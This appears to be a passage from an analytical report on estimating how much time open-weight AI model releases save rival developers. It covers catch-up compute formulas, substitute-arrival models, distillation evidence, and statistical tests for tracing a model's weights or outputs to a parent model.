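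The formula also treats growth in compute and growth in efficiency as independent, which they probably aren't. Parrack estimates that a 3.5-fold compute advantage could make research about 1.9 times as fast. If a leader with that advantage improves its efficiency tenfold a year, the rival's own discoveries would improve its efficiency only 3.4-fold a year. If the rival's compute triples each year, it would then take 12 months to close a tenfold shortfall, instead of 8.1. A rival that copies the leader's methods would be delayed less.

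Gundlach and colleagues found that some innovations save more compute in larger training runs. In their experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with a lot of compute more than smaller ones. A rival that trains smaller models may therefore improve more slowly than the frontier trend suggests, and its efficiency gains may also shrink if its compute stops growing. The experiments used models of under 30 million parameters, so the size of this effect in modern training runs is uncertain.

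### How large the multiplier could be

Most of the evidence on k concerns distillation. In April 2026, Epoch AI reviewed DeepSeek's distillation of its R1 reasoning model into Qwen2.5, a family of smaller models from Alibaba. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the distilled models matched ordinary ones that had used several times more pre-training compute. On MATH, a set of competition problems, they matched ordinary models that had used more than a hundred times as much.

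A saving that varies this much between two tests can't be used as a general value of k. The smaller distilled models were also less capable. On GPQA Diamond, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-parameter student 62.1% and the 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8%.

Epoch AI's broader example is Olmo 3, an open model that beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens. Because the models are the same size, it also used a sixth of the training compute. But distillation was only one part of Olmo 3's training recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper bound on distillation's contribution. These figures all exclude the compute used to train the teacher, which is reasonable when someone else has paid for it.

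Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap "several times" but doesn't close it. If that means a k between two and six, the saving is 3.8 to 9.8 months when compute and efficiency both triple each year, or 2.4 to 6.3 months if efficiency instead grows tenfold each year.

A recent delay gives some evidence of how much a rival loses when distillation becomes harder. Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026, and one of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason it was late. Z.AI then hoped to release it by the end of the year, but the new chip rule threatened a longer delay. At the illustrative growth rates, a one-month delay corresponds to a lost multiplier of only 1.2. This probably understates the effect of distillation as a whole, since the safeguards may have blocked only some of it and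 Z.AI had already benefited from earlier outputs. It does suggest that partial access to a teacher can be worth much less than the laboratory comparisons imply.

The Decoder reports that when Kimi K3 was released, Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said distillation alone could not explain its results. If he is right, an analyst who credits a rival's whole advance to distillation will overestimate k.

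These examples also don't isolate what open weights add, because they compare a distilled model with an undistilled one. Distillation in the strict sense trains the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible next tokens. A rival with the weights can calculate those probabilities, but a hosted service may return only the finished text, so the weights could give a larger k than hosted access does.

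### Testing the formula on DeepSeek-V3

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B on 23 July 2024, and DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December, 156 days later. Epoch AI's figures allow a test of whether the formula would have predicted this:

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |
| ECI score | 128.05 | 132.34 |

An analyst in July 2024 who knew that DeepSeek had enough compute for a training run of 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP would have calculated an 11.2-fold shortfall relative to Meta's model. The formula gives 13.2 months to close that gap if compute and efficiency each triple every year, or 8.5 months if efficiency instead grows tenfold a year. Adding training time lengthens both estimates. DeepSeek took at most 5.1 months, and its model scored 4.3 points higher than Meta's.

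The error looks larger in hindsight, because DeepSeek's December run was no larger than the one the analyst assumed for July, so efficiency gains had to close the whole shortfall. At a tenfold gain a year, that should have taken 12.6 months. To close it in 5.1 months, efficiency would have had to grow more than 280-fold a year.

DeepSeek could download Llama's weights from July, so the 5.1 months to December are a T(with), while the formula estimates T(without) at 13.2 months. If the release caused the whole difference, it saved DeepSeek 13.2 − 5.1 = 8.1 months, which corresponds to k = 4.4.

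But the formula's prediction is just as late for a model whose weights nobody released. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and speculatively puts OpenAI's o1 at 4 × 10²⁵. According to the formula, DeepSeek should have needed 12.6 months to close that tenfold gap. R1 came out 4.3 months after o1-preview, 8.3 months sooner than predicted. DeepSeek might have learned something from o1's announcement or outputs, but it had no weights to download. An eight-month error in the formula is therefore not evidence that a weights release saved a rival eight months.

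### Why the predicted date was too late

The most likely fault is in E\*. The formula assumes Meta used Llama's compute as efficiently as DeepSeek could, and Meta probably didn't. One critic commenting on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* described Llama 3.1 405B as widely believed to have made up for poor efficiency with a lot of compute. Meta soon did better with Llama 4 Maverick, which scored 133.5 on ECI in April 2025 with a seventeenth of the compute.

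Chinese labs were also closer to Llama than their compute alone would indicate. In June 2024, Alibaba's Qwen2-72B scored 125.5 with 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 2.6 points short of Llama 3.1 405B. Based on how scores rose with compute within the Llama 3.1 family, a developer could close that gap with 2.5 times the compute. With compute and efficiency each tripling every year, a Chinese lab should have matched Llama about five months after Qwen2-72B, in early November, which is much closer to what happened.

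The corrected formula can still be wrong. On the same assumptions, it predicts that a Chinese lab would need 13.5 months to get from Qwen2-72B to DeepSeek-V3's higher score, but DeepSeek took 6.6 months. Estimating the shortfall from ECI also makes the method depend on test scores, which a compute projection was supposed to avoid. Still, an analyst who has a score for the rival's current model should use it, because a ratio of raw compute can be wrong by several times.

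Models vary widely even after allowing for compute, release date and developer. Among models from the same developer, Mertens and colleagues found a 41-fold difference in efficiency between the 90th and 10th percentiles, which is equivalent to 20 months at the illustrative growth rates. Their finding that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier seems to favour the formula, but a rival catching up with a released model is trying to reach a fixed level that someone else has already reached. Among major developers, the compute needed for one low, fixed score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold over the study period.

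Efficiency can also jump. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some benchmarks. A lab that adopts such a method makes up a tenfold shortfall as soon as it gets the method working, whereas an estimate that assumes smooth growth spreads the gain over a year or more. DeepSeek's quick response to o1 is consistent with a jump.

The growth rates are also biased. According to *Selection bias in observational estimates of algorithmic progress*, they come out too high if developers with less compute tend to have better algorithms, and too low if developers with more compute do. Either is possible, because a shortage of chips pushes a lab to use compute more efficiently, but a lab with many chips can test more ideas. Correcting for this bias could lower the estimated rate severalfold, which would increase the estimate of months saved.

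### Efficiency trends that already include earlier releases

An efficiency trend can include help from earlier releases, as can a trend line through a rival's test scores. MIRI's 20-fold estimate, which covers developers catching up with a level already reached, can include gains from distillation and imitation.

Suppose a rival's efficiency grows 20-fold a year with the help of everything others publish, and would grow sixfold a year without it. If its compute triples each year and it starts with a tenfold shortfall, it would take 6.7 months to catch up at the higher rate and 9.6 months at the lower. Using the higher rate for a world in which nobody published would therefore put T(without) almost three months too early and underestimate the saving by the same amount.

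In this example, the 20-fold rate suits the case where one developer withholds one model, and the sixfold rate suits the case where every leading developer stops publishing. Ho and colleagues removed distilled models from their data, which makes their estimate the better starting point for the second case. Their estimate still includes some spillovers, because the remaining developers read each other's papers and hired each other's staff.

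## Counting the rival's other sources of the same capability

A compute projection estimates when the rival would have its own model. But the rival needs only one source of the capability, so the counterfactual date is when the earliest source becomes available. Commey lists independent development, theft, leaks, distillation, access bought through intermediaries, and releases by other developers as possible sources.

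Some of these routes stay open even when a developer refuses to sell to the rival. Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes resellers that supplied Chinese labs with access. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

### Adding up the routes

Commey's model gives each route a constant arrival rate. A rate of 2 a year means that the route takes six months on average to supply a usable substitute, and that the chance of one arriving next week is the same however long the rival has already waited. If the routes are independent, their rates add:

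λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + …

expected wait = 1 / λ

Three routes that each take a year on average have a combined rate of three per year, so the expected wait for the first to succeed is four months. An analyst who took the earliest of the three average dates would have estimated a year.

Now suppose the developer publishes today and the rival needs a time ℓ to absorb the model. If a substitute arrives before then, the release saves nothing. The probability that none has arrived is e^(−λℓ). In that case the rival would still have had an average wait of 1/λ ahead of it, because with a constant rate the time already spent waiting doesn't shorten the time left. Multiplying the two gives

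expected saving = e^(−λℓ) / λ

Commey sets λ at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries, as an illustration, not a measurement. With an absorption time of three months (ℓ = 0.25), the expected saving is 10 months. Adding another source at a rate of 2 a year raises the total rate to 2.95 and cuts the saving to 1.9 months.

A rate of 2 a year is plausible for open releases. Moonshot usually puts out a major release every six months, so a lab that could make do with any new Moonshot model would get a new source about twice a year. If the loss of overseas computing doubled that interval, the rate would fall to 1 a year and the saving would rise to 3.8 months.

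The possible savings vary widely around the averages. At λ = 0.95, the median saving is just under six months, but the release has a 21% chance of saving nothing and a 10% chance of saving more than 26 months. At λ = 2.95, the chance of saving nothing is 52%, so the median is zero.

If an analyst uses the average wait for F, the formula S = F − A gives a saving of only 1.1 months at the higher rate. This is too low because the formula counts a negative saving whenever a substitute arrives before the rival has absorbed the release, even though the true saving in those cases is zero.

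The rates also have to count substitutes only once the rival can use them. If 2 is the rate at which other developers publish, and the rival would need three months to absorb their models as well, the saving is 3.2 months instead of 1.9.

### Releases that can replace each other

Suppose the source at rate 2 consists of other developers' open releases. The rival's expected wait then depends on who publishes:

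| Who publishes | Rival's expected wait in months |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 12.6 |
| Only the other developers | 4.1 |
| Only this developer | 2.7 |
| This developer and the others | 2.1 |

This developer's release saves the rival just under two months if the others publish anyway, and the others' releases save it about half a month if this developer publishes anyway. These estimates add up to about two and a half months, but stopping all the releases would delay the rival by ten and a half months.

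The discrepancy is largest when two developers publish identical models on the same day. Withholding only one would not delay the rival at all, but withholding both would delay it by ten months.

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of hands-on biology knowledge relevant to weapons. Two open models already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, performed comparably. The release of gpt-oss-120b therefore probably saved very little time for anyone who needed only what that test measures, though the three releases together may have saved more.

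Adding up single-release estimates can also overstate the total saving. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, point out that people could combine two models with different strengths for more harmful uses than either allows alone. If a rival needs both models to save any time, withholding either one removes the whole saving, so adding the two estimates counts that saving twice.

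A developer deciding alone should estimate how many months its own release would save the rival, assuming everyone else's releases remain available. A government considering a rule for many developers should remove from the calculation every release the rule would stop, and no others. For example, a US rule would not stop a Chinese lab from publishing, so Chinese releases should stay in.

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, make a similar distinction for risk. A "post-AI" baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available, while a "pre-AI" baseline excludes modern AI, for instance by assuming 2023 technology. They found that developers did not consistently specify which baseline they used. A post-AI baseline suits an estimate for a single release. A pre-AI baseline excludes too much even for estimating the effect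 of a policy covering all open releases, because it also removes the closed models that a rival could use or distil.

One developer's decision to release a model may affect whether others release theirs. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese labs published weights after DeepSeek released R1, and that Baidu cited DeepSeek when it gave up its commitment to closed models. If R1 caused some of those releases, an analyst estimating how many months R1 saved a rival should leave them out of the scenario in which R1 was never released.

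The Shapley value, a method from game theory, can divide the ten and a half months among the releases. It averages what each release contributes over every order in which they could be added. The result is about six months for this developer and four and a half for the others. These shares add up to the total, but six months differs from what the rival would lose if this developer alone held back, so the developer shouldn't use it to decide whether to do so.

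### When the rates are not constant

Constant rates simplify the calculation but aren't required. For any pattern of arrivals, the expected saving is the area from ℓ onward under the curve showing the probability that no substitute has arrived yet. Commey suggests a Weibull distribution as one extension, which lets a route's rate rise or fall over time.

The constant-rate assumption is least accurate for the rival's own training run. A rate of 0.95 gives the rival a 21% chance of finishing within three months, even if it won't have enough chips until next year. If its own model were instead certain to arrive in 12.6 months, which is the same average wait, and the other source stayed at rate 2, the release would save 2.9 months instead of 1.9.

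Regular releases by others have the opposite effect. Suppose the rival's own route again has its constant rate, but usable open models now arrive exactly six months apart, and the analyst doesn't know when the last one came. The saving drops to about half a month, because the next model can't be more than six months away.

Developers also change their minds about releasing open models. Epoch AI contrasts Mark Zuckerberg's July 2024 essay in favour of open models with later reports that Meta's next generation would be closed, and then that Meta would "eventually" offer open versions. A rate based on Meta's past releases would not have predicted those changes.

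If the rate is uncertain, the analyst should average the savings, not the rates. When rates of 0.95 and 2.95 are equally likely, the expected saving is about six months, halfway between the two results above. Putting the average rate of 1.95 into the formula gives only 3.8 months.

In this example, the average rate also falls over time, even though each possible rate is constant. After a year with no substitute, the slower rate has become much more likely, and the average has fallen to 1.19. The same problem occurs in medical research. *Does your cost-effectiveness model answer the question of interest?* (2026) models patients for whom a treatment's relative effect never changes, yet the effect across the group drifts over time because higher-risk patients get worse and drop out of the comparison sooner.

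Withholding a model can itself raise the rate at which a rival finds a substitute. In Commey's model, each actor chooses how much effort to put into finding one, and puts in more when access is worth more to it. A rival that has relied on free models may invest heavily in its own once the releases stop. An analyst who estimates the rate from the years of free models would then put T(without) too late and overestimate the saving.

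### When one event slows several routes

Commey's model rules out common shocks, but chip controls are one. They limit the rival's own training runs and those of other Chinese labs whose open models it might use. They also limit distillation, because Anthropic argues that extracting a model's capabilities at scale requires advanced chips. The Business Times reports that the latest US computing restrictions threaten to delay the next models of both Z.AI and Moonshot.

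Whether the two rates in the earlier example fall together or independently matters most for severe shocks. Suppose there is an even chance that new controls halve both rates. The release saves 5.6 months if they do and 1.9 if they don't, so the expected saving is 3.8 months. If each rate had its own separate chance of halving, the expected saving would be 3.5 months, which is close enough. But if the controls cut the rates by 90%, the expected saving is 20 months when the rates fall together and 13 when they fall separately.

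A practical fix is to define a few scenarios, such as strict and loose chip controls, and estimate the rates within each. The analyst then calculates the saving in each scenario and averages the results, weighted by each scenario's probability. Independence is easier to defend within a scenario because the main shared cause is fixed.

Distillation is usually a step in building the rival's own model. Epoch AI expects labs that distil to still need their own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, and the infrastructure for it. If a compute projection already includes the efficiency gained from distillation, adding a separate distillation rate counts that gain twice.

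Anthropic reports that the Chinese lab MiniMax, which was already collecting training data from Anthropic's models, redirected nearly half its traffic to a new model within 24 hours of its release. This was only the start of data collection from that model, and MiniMax still had to train on the data before it had a substitute.

Sources disagree about how much the distilled data helped. Anthropic counted over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek, and attributes a significant part of the labs' progress to such extraction. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is useful but far from the main driver of Chinese progress. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* accepts that distillation can help labs catch up faster, but judges that these particular campaigns had a very mixed impact. An analyst should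 therefore at least show the estimated saving with and without distillation.

### What counts as an adequate substitute

Commey's model treats a substitute as either adequate or not, which works only if the capability is defined narrowly. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute study that estimated a four-to-seven-month cyber gap, used two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5. So V4-Pro could replace Opus 4.5 for a rival that wanted help with short tasks, but not for one that wanted an agent for long attacks.

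A substitute can be more attractive because it is cheaper to run. AISI put the cost of a long run in the simulated network at about $85 for Opus 4.5 and $1.19 for V4-Pro. But a substitute may also need hardware that the rival lacks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI accelerator chips for running Kimi K3, so a lab without them may have to wait for a smaller model.

Suppose a rival could use the release from month 3, a partial substitute from month 5 and a full equivalent from month 13. The release saves two months if the partial substitute is adequate and ten if it isn't. If the partial substitute handles 60% of the rival's work, then without the release the rival would lose all use of the capability for two months and 40% of it for another eight, which is equivalent to losing 5.2 months of full use. That figure measures lost use rather than the wait for either substitute, so an analyst should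 report it alongside the two-month and ten-month results.

The rival may also hold an adequate substitute already, in which case the release saves nothing. Checking this is harder than it sounds. Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing ones, and Williams and colleagues warn that developers' public statements about their models can be incomplete or exaggerated. When the evidence is unclear, the analyst can assign a probability p that an existing model is good enough:

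expected saving = (1 − p) × e^(−λℓ) / λ

At even odds, the ten-month saving becomes five.

### What nobody has measured

Commey lists six unmeasured quantities that the model needs, most of which concern harm and defence. The most relevant here is the time sophisticated actors need to get an adequate substitute through any channel, which is the wait until T(without). Another is the time and cost for less well-resourced defenders to get a substitute they can legally use. A small AI company may be closer to that group than to a state agency, so the model would need a lower rate for it.

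AISI's figure of four to seven months is a release-date lag, the time between the release of a closed model and of an open one that performs about as well. It should not be used as an estimate of substitution time, which Commey treats separately and which ends when a particular actor can use a substitute from any source. A rival with a stolen copy could have a usable substitute before the open release, and one without the hardware could have to wait until long after it.

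The saving implied by the same lag also depends on how an analyst uses it. If the lag is treated as the average wait in the constant-rate formula, with three months' absorption, the saving is 1.9 to 4.6 months. It rises to four to seven months if the lag is treated as a fixed delay before another developer publishes and both models take equally long to absorb. AISI's data don't support one reading over the other, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps by Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

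Commey proposes keeping better records by tracking four dates for every model: its announcement, the start of hosted access, the publication of its weights, and its deployment by each kind of actor. For Kimi K3, hosted access began with the announcement on 16 July 2026, and the weights followed eleven days later. Those dates don't show when any particular lab got the model working, which an analyst needs to know to calculate that lab's absorption time.

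## Tracing the release in the rival's architecture, code, weights and outputs

The estimates so far assume that the rival used the release. An analyst can often check this, because borrowed parts leave traces in what the rival builds with them. Some traces prove use and others only suggest it. None gives T(without), so the analyst must also estimate how long the rival would have needed to build or replace each borrowed part.

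### Architecture and configuration files

An open-weight model comes with a configuration file that lists design choices such as the number of layers, their width and the type of attention. The weight files also contain a name for each tensor (an array of weights). An analyst can compare these details between two models in minutes.

When the Chinese lab 01.AI released Yi-34B in November 2023, it used the architecture of Meta's Llama models but renamed two of the tensors. After an outside developer noticed, 01.AI restored the Llama names and said that it had trained the weights from scratch. The matching architecture is consistent with that claim, because an architecture sets the size and arrangement of the tensors but not the values of the weights in them.

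Many unrelated models have the same architecture. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, compared 21 models that use the architecture of the 7-billion-parameter Llama. Of the 210 pairs, 141 were unrelated, so an analyst who took a matching configuration file as proof of shared weights would have been wrong about two-thirds of the time.

A lab can also copy a design openly and still do its own training. Moonshot reused DeepSeek-V3's architecture for Kimi K2, but Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, found no statistically significant link between the two models' weights. Moonshot saved the time it would have spent finding an equally good design, but it did not save any training time.

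The origin of a design can be hard to establish. Llama's main components came from earlier papers by other labs, so a rival whose model has the same components may have copied Llama or read the same papers. Even a rival that copied Llama may have worked from Meta's technical report, which Meta could have published without the weights.

### Training code and dependencies

Training code gives firmer evidence of use. Analysts look for this evidence in public repositories, licence notices, technical reports and lists of dependencies (the software packages a program loads). A repository's history can also show when the developer added a package.

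In September 2019, Nvidia published Megatron-LM, software that spreads the training of a large language model over many GPUs. Meta used Megatron-LM code for OPT-175B, AI21 Labs for Jurassic-1-Jumbo, EleutherAI for GPT-NeoX-20B and the BigScience project for BLOOM. All four models follow the general design of GPT-3, whose training software OpenAI had not released.

Megatron-LM's wide adoption suggests that it was valuable, but doesn't show how many months it saved. Google trained PaLM with other tools, and the Chinese developers of PanGu-α used Huawei's MindSpore. Adopting Megatron-LM also took time. Sid Black, a main contributor to GPT-NeoX-20B, found it very fast but frustrating and time-consuming to extend. The saving is therefore the time a lab would have needed to write or adopt something else, minus the time it spent adapting Megatron-LM.

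An analyst estimating how much time a release of weights saved should assume that such tools would have been available even without the release, unless the developer published them as part of it.

### A weight test, step by step

Before training starts, a developer fills a model's arrays with random numbers. Two models that start from different random numbers end up with their internal units in unrelated orders, even if they learn from the same data. A model that continues training from released weights keeps the order it started with. Zhu and colleagues use this to test two models with the same architecture:

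1. Take the same weight matrix from the same layer of both models. Each of its n rows belongs to one internal unit.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between every row of the first matrix and every row of the second. Rows that point in the same direction score 1, and unrelated rows score about 0.
3. Pair each row of the first matrix with a different row of the second, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
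4. For each pair, note the difference d between the two rows' positions, and calculate the rank correlation ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).
5. Convert ρ into a p-value, the probability that two unrelated models would give a correlation at least this high. To do this, calculate t = ρ√((n − 2) / (1 − ρ²)) and compare it with a t-distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom.
6. Repeat for all L layers and add up the results as X = −2Σ ln p. Compare X with a chi-squared distribution with 2L degrees of freedom to get one p-value for the whole model.

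If one model descends from the other, each row usually pairs with the same-numbered row in the other model, and ρ is close to 1. Rows of unrelated models pair at random, so with 10,000 rows, ρ would fall within 0.02 of zero 95% of the time.

Models fine-tuned from Llama 2 gave p-values of about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could represent. Models unrelated to Llama 2 gave values between 0.16 and 0.60. The test also linked Llemma to Llama 2, even though Llemma's developers had trained it on 750 billion more tokens, over a third as many as Meta used for Llama 2.

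The threshold an analyst chooses sets the false-positive rate. At a threshold of 0.05, about seven of the 141 unrelated pairs would look related by chance. Dividing that threshold by the number of pairs gives 0.00035, which keeps the chance of any false match to at most 5%. Real descendants score so far below this stricter threshold that it misses almost none of them.

That guarantee holds only if the developer's training method treats all internal units alike. The test also fails if a developer shuffles the units after training. Zhu and colleagues built a second test that handles shuffling and different architectures, but it has no mathematical guarantee. They tried their tests on two OLMo models they had trained on the same data from different random starts. One of the 16 p-values, 0.027, came from the second test and would have counted as a match at the 0.05 threshold. One such result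 in 16 is about what chance would produce.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) combines several weight comparisons into a public tool. The tool identified the correct parent for all 13 derived models and produced no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs. That result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to 2.8%, so screening 1,000 unrelated models could produce as many as 28 false matches. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the 107 pairs reuse a small number of models. The tool reports a match only at a probability of 0.9 or more and treats probabilities between 0.5 and 0.9 as inconclusive.

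### Two disputes over weights

On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. Soon afterwards, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, argued that Huawei had built it from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. In every layer, they measured how widely the weights vary within each of four attention matrices. For each matrix, they then compared between models the curve of this variation from the first layer to the last.

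The correlations between the curves for Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. For most other pairs of models, the correlations were between 0.3 and 0.7. Yoon and colleagues also showed that the curves stay similar when a developer converts an ordinary model into a mixture-of-experts model, as Alibaba did with an earlier Qwen model.

Huawei denied the accusation and said it had trained Pangu from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, The Decoder reports. It acknowledged using other developers' open-source code, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*.

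The correlation is a reason for suspicion, but weaker evidence than a row-matching test would give. Each curve has only one point per layer, and neighbouring layers tend to be alike, so two smooth curves can match closely by chance. Correlations within the Qwen family also reached 0.9, which suggests similar training methods can produce similar curves. Bin Adil and Aamir note that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute, and Zhang and Goldstein list Pangu's origin as unclear.

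In 2026, the South Korean company Upstage faced a similar accusation over Solar Open 100B, a model it said it had trained from scratch. Another Korean company, Sionic AI, reported a cosine similarity of 0.99 between some of the model's weights and those of Z.AI's GLM-4.5-Air. The weights came from LayerNorm, a step that keeps the numbers passing through each layer in a stable range.

LayerNorm weights are nearly all positive, which makes cosine similarity misleading. For example, the lists (0.9, 1.0, 1.1) and (1.1, 1.0, 0.9) have a cosine similarity of 0.99 because all their numbers are close to 1, even though one list rises as the other falls. Subtracting each list's average before comparing them gives their correlation, which is −1.

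Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* made this correction and withdrew the original conclusion:

| Pair | Cosine similarity | Correlation after subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM-4.5-Air and INTELLECT-3, a model fine-tuned from it | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Solar Open and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.99 | 0.02 |

On the corrected measure, Solar Open is no closer to GLM than to Phi, an unrelated model. This removes the evidence for copying, but Sionic AI says LayerNorm weights alone can't establish where a model came from.

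Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, pointed out that the disputed weights make up only about 0.0004% of the model. According to Digital Today, he said this shows that the other 99.9996% is completely different from other models. That doesn't follow, because the LayerNorm analysis didn't cover the rest. Kim also argued that a from-scratch model may use another model's architecture or the style of its inference code, but not its trained weights. An estimate of months saved has to count all three, since each can save time.

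### Outputs that point to a teacher

Tests that compare model weights can't detect distillation. The student model starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues' test classifies student and teacher as independent. An analyst has to look for signs of the teacher in the student's outputs instead.

The clearest evidence of copying is output that only the original model is likely to produce. In 2024, investigators asked a model called Llama3-V about rare oracle bone inscriptions, an ancient form of Chinese writing. Its answers were part of the evidence that its developers had copied MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Output that identifies a model as Claude is weaker evidence, since the model's training data may include Claude conversations that users posted online.

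Other tests look for statistical patterns in a model's outputs. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often models give each possible one-token answer. It finds a distance of 0.141 between Palmyra X5, which the American company Writer markets as its own model, and Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3-235B. That is about the same as the median distance between two samples from the same model, 0.140. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the service runs Qwen or a very similar model.

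Most results are less clear. At the threshold where the rates of missed and false matches are equal, both are 7.3%. In the study's trials, that threshold misses about 12 of 165 true matches and accepts about 1,975 of 27,060 non-matches. An analyst who searches many models for a possible teacher should therefore expect false matches unless the distance is unusually small.

Further training can also hide a model's origin. Nvidia built Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B from Llama, but its outputs are closer to those of Qwen models than to those of any Llama model in the study.

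Shared training data can make models look alike even when they share no weights. *TokenPrint* (2026) compares models by the tokens associated with their near-final layers. In its results, the group of pairs with the highest average similarity had no weights in common. Pythia models trained on identical data scored up to 0.51, while unrelated models averaged 0.22.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) offers a more rigorous test. Models memorise text from late in training better than text from early on. If a suspect model tends to assign higher probability to passages that came later in the original model's training, it probably descends from the original. The test gives exact p-values, but the analyst needs the order of the original training data, which developers rarely publish, and may need a lot of text from the suspect model.

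### From dependence to months

If the evidence proves that the rival built its model from the release, that model's launch date is the latest possible T(with). But the proof doesn't help to estimate T(without), however strong it is, so a p-value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ is equally compatible with a saving of one week and a saving of two years.

Even if Huawei started Pangu from Qwen's weights, the time this saved is very uncertain. Huawei reported training the model on 13 trillion tokens, which, if true, means it still carried out a very large training run of its own. Qwen's weights might have saved a few weeks of training, or they might have rescued a project whose own early runs had failed.

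To estimate the saving, an analyst can treat the rival's work as a project made up of tasks:

1. List the parts that the rival borrowed.
2. For each part, estimate how long the rival would have needed to build it or to replace it from another source, and use the shorter time.
3. Work out which tasks have to wait for others.
4. Find the longest chain of dependent tasks, called the critical path, with the borrowed parts and again without them. The difference in length is the months saved.

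Take a hypothetical rival that wants a coding agent and has a separate team for each task:

| Task | Months | Can start after |
|---|---|---|
| Choose an architecture | 2 | – |
| Write training code | 3 | – |
| Collect and clean data | 5 | – |
| Pretrain the model | 3 | Architecture, code and data |
| Build practice tasks for the agent | 6 | – |
| Train the model on those tasks | 2 | Pretraining and practice tasks |

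Without the release, pretraining starts in month 5, when the data is ready, and ends in month 8. The final training ends in month 10.

The release saves the rival two months. The rival skips the first four tasks, which add up to 13 months of work, and spends one month getting the released model to run. But the practice tasks still take until month 6, so the final training ends in month 8. Simply subtracting the one month from the 13 would overstate the saving as 12 months.

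The simple sum overestimates the time saved because it includes the architecture and the code, which other teams would have finished while the rival was still collecting data. Adding up only the tasks on the original critical path also overestimates it. Data and pretraining take eight months, but removing them saves less than that because the practice tasks then become the bottleneck.

The next table shows what the rival saves by borrowing different parts. The last column assumes that the practice tasks take only two months to build.

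| What the rival borrows | Simple sum | Months saved | Months saved with quicker practice tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Training code | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Data | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Architecture, code and data | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Trained weights | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Substitutes can reduce the saving further. If another developer's open model would have been running by month 5, the rival would still have had to wait until month 6 for the practice tasks. The release would then have saved nothing, even though the rival did build on it.

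If the rival is short of staff and one team has to do all the work except monitoring the pretraining run, the project takes 18 months without the release and nine with it. This nine-month saving is much closer to the sum of the time saved on each task, because the tasks can no longer run in parallel. An analyst therefore needs to know how many people the rival has as well as what it borrowed.

The durations are also guesses, so the analyst should average the savings across the possible durations, as with uncertain arrival rates. Suppose collecting the data is equally likely to take one month or nine, which still averages five. With separate teams, the release saves nothing in the first case and six months in the second. The expected saving is therefore three months, while using the average duration would give two.

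### American companies that build on Chinese models

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that borrowing goes both ways. The American cases are useful because the companies have disclosed details that an outside analyst would usually have to guess.

Cursor, which makes coding software, launched its Composer 2 model on 19 March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. Users spotted a reference to Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot confirmed the next day that Composer 2 was built on Kimi, in a statement quoted by Willison (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that it should have named Kimi from the start, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*.

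A Cursor employee said the base model accounted for roughly a quarter of the pretraining, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese* (2026). Composer 2.5 has the same base, and Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026) attributes 85% of that model's total compute to Cursor's own training.

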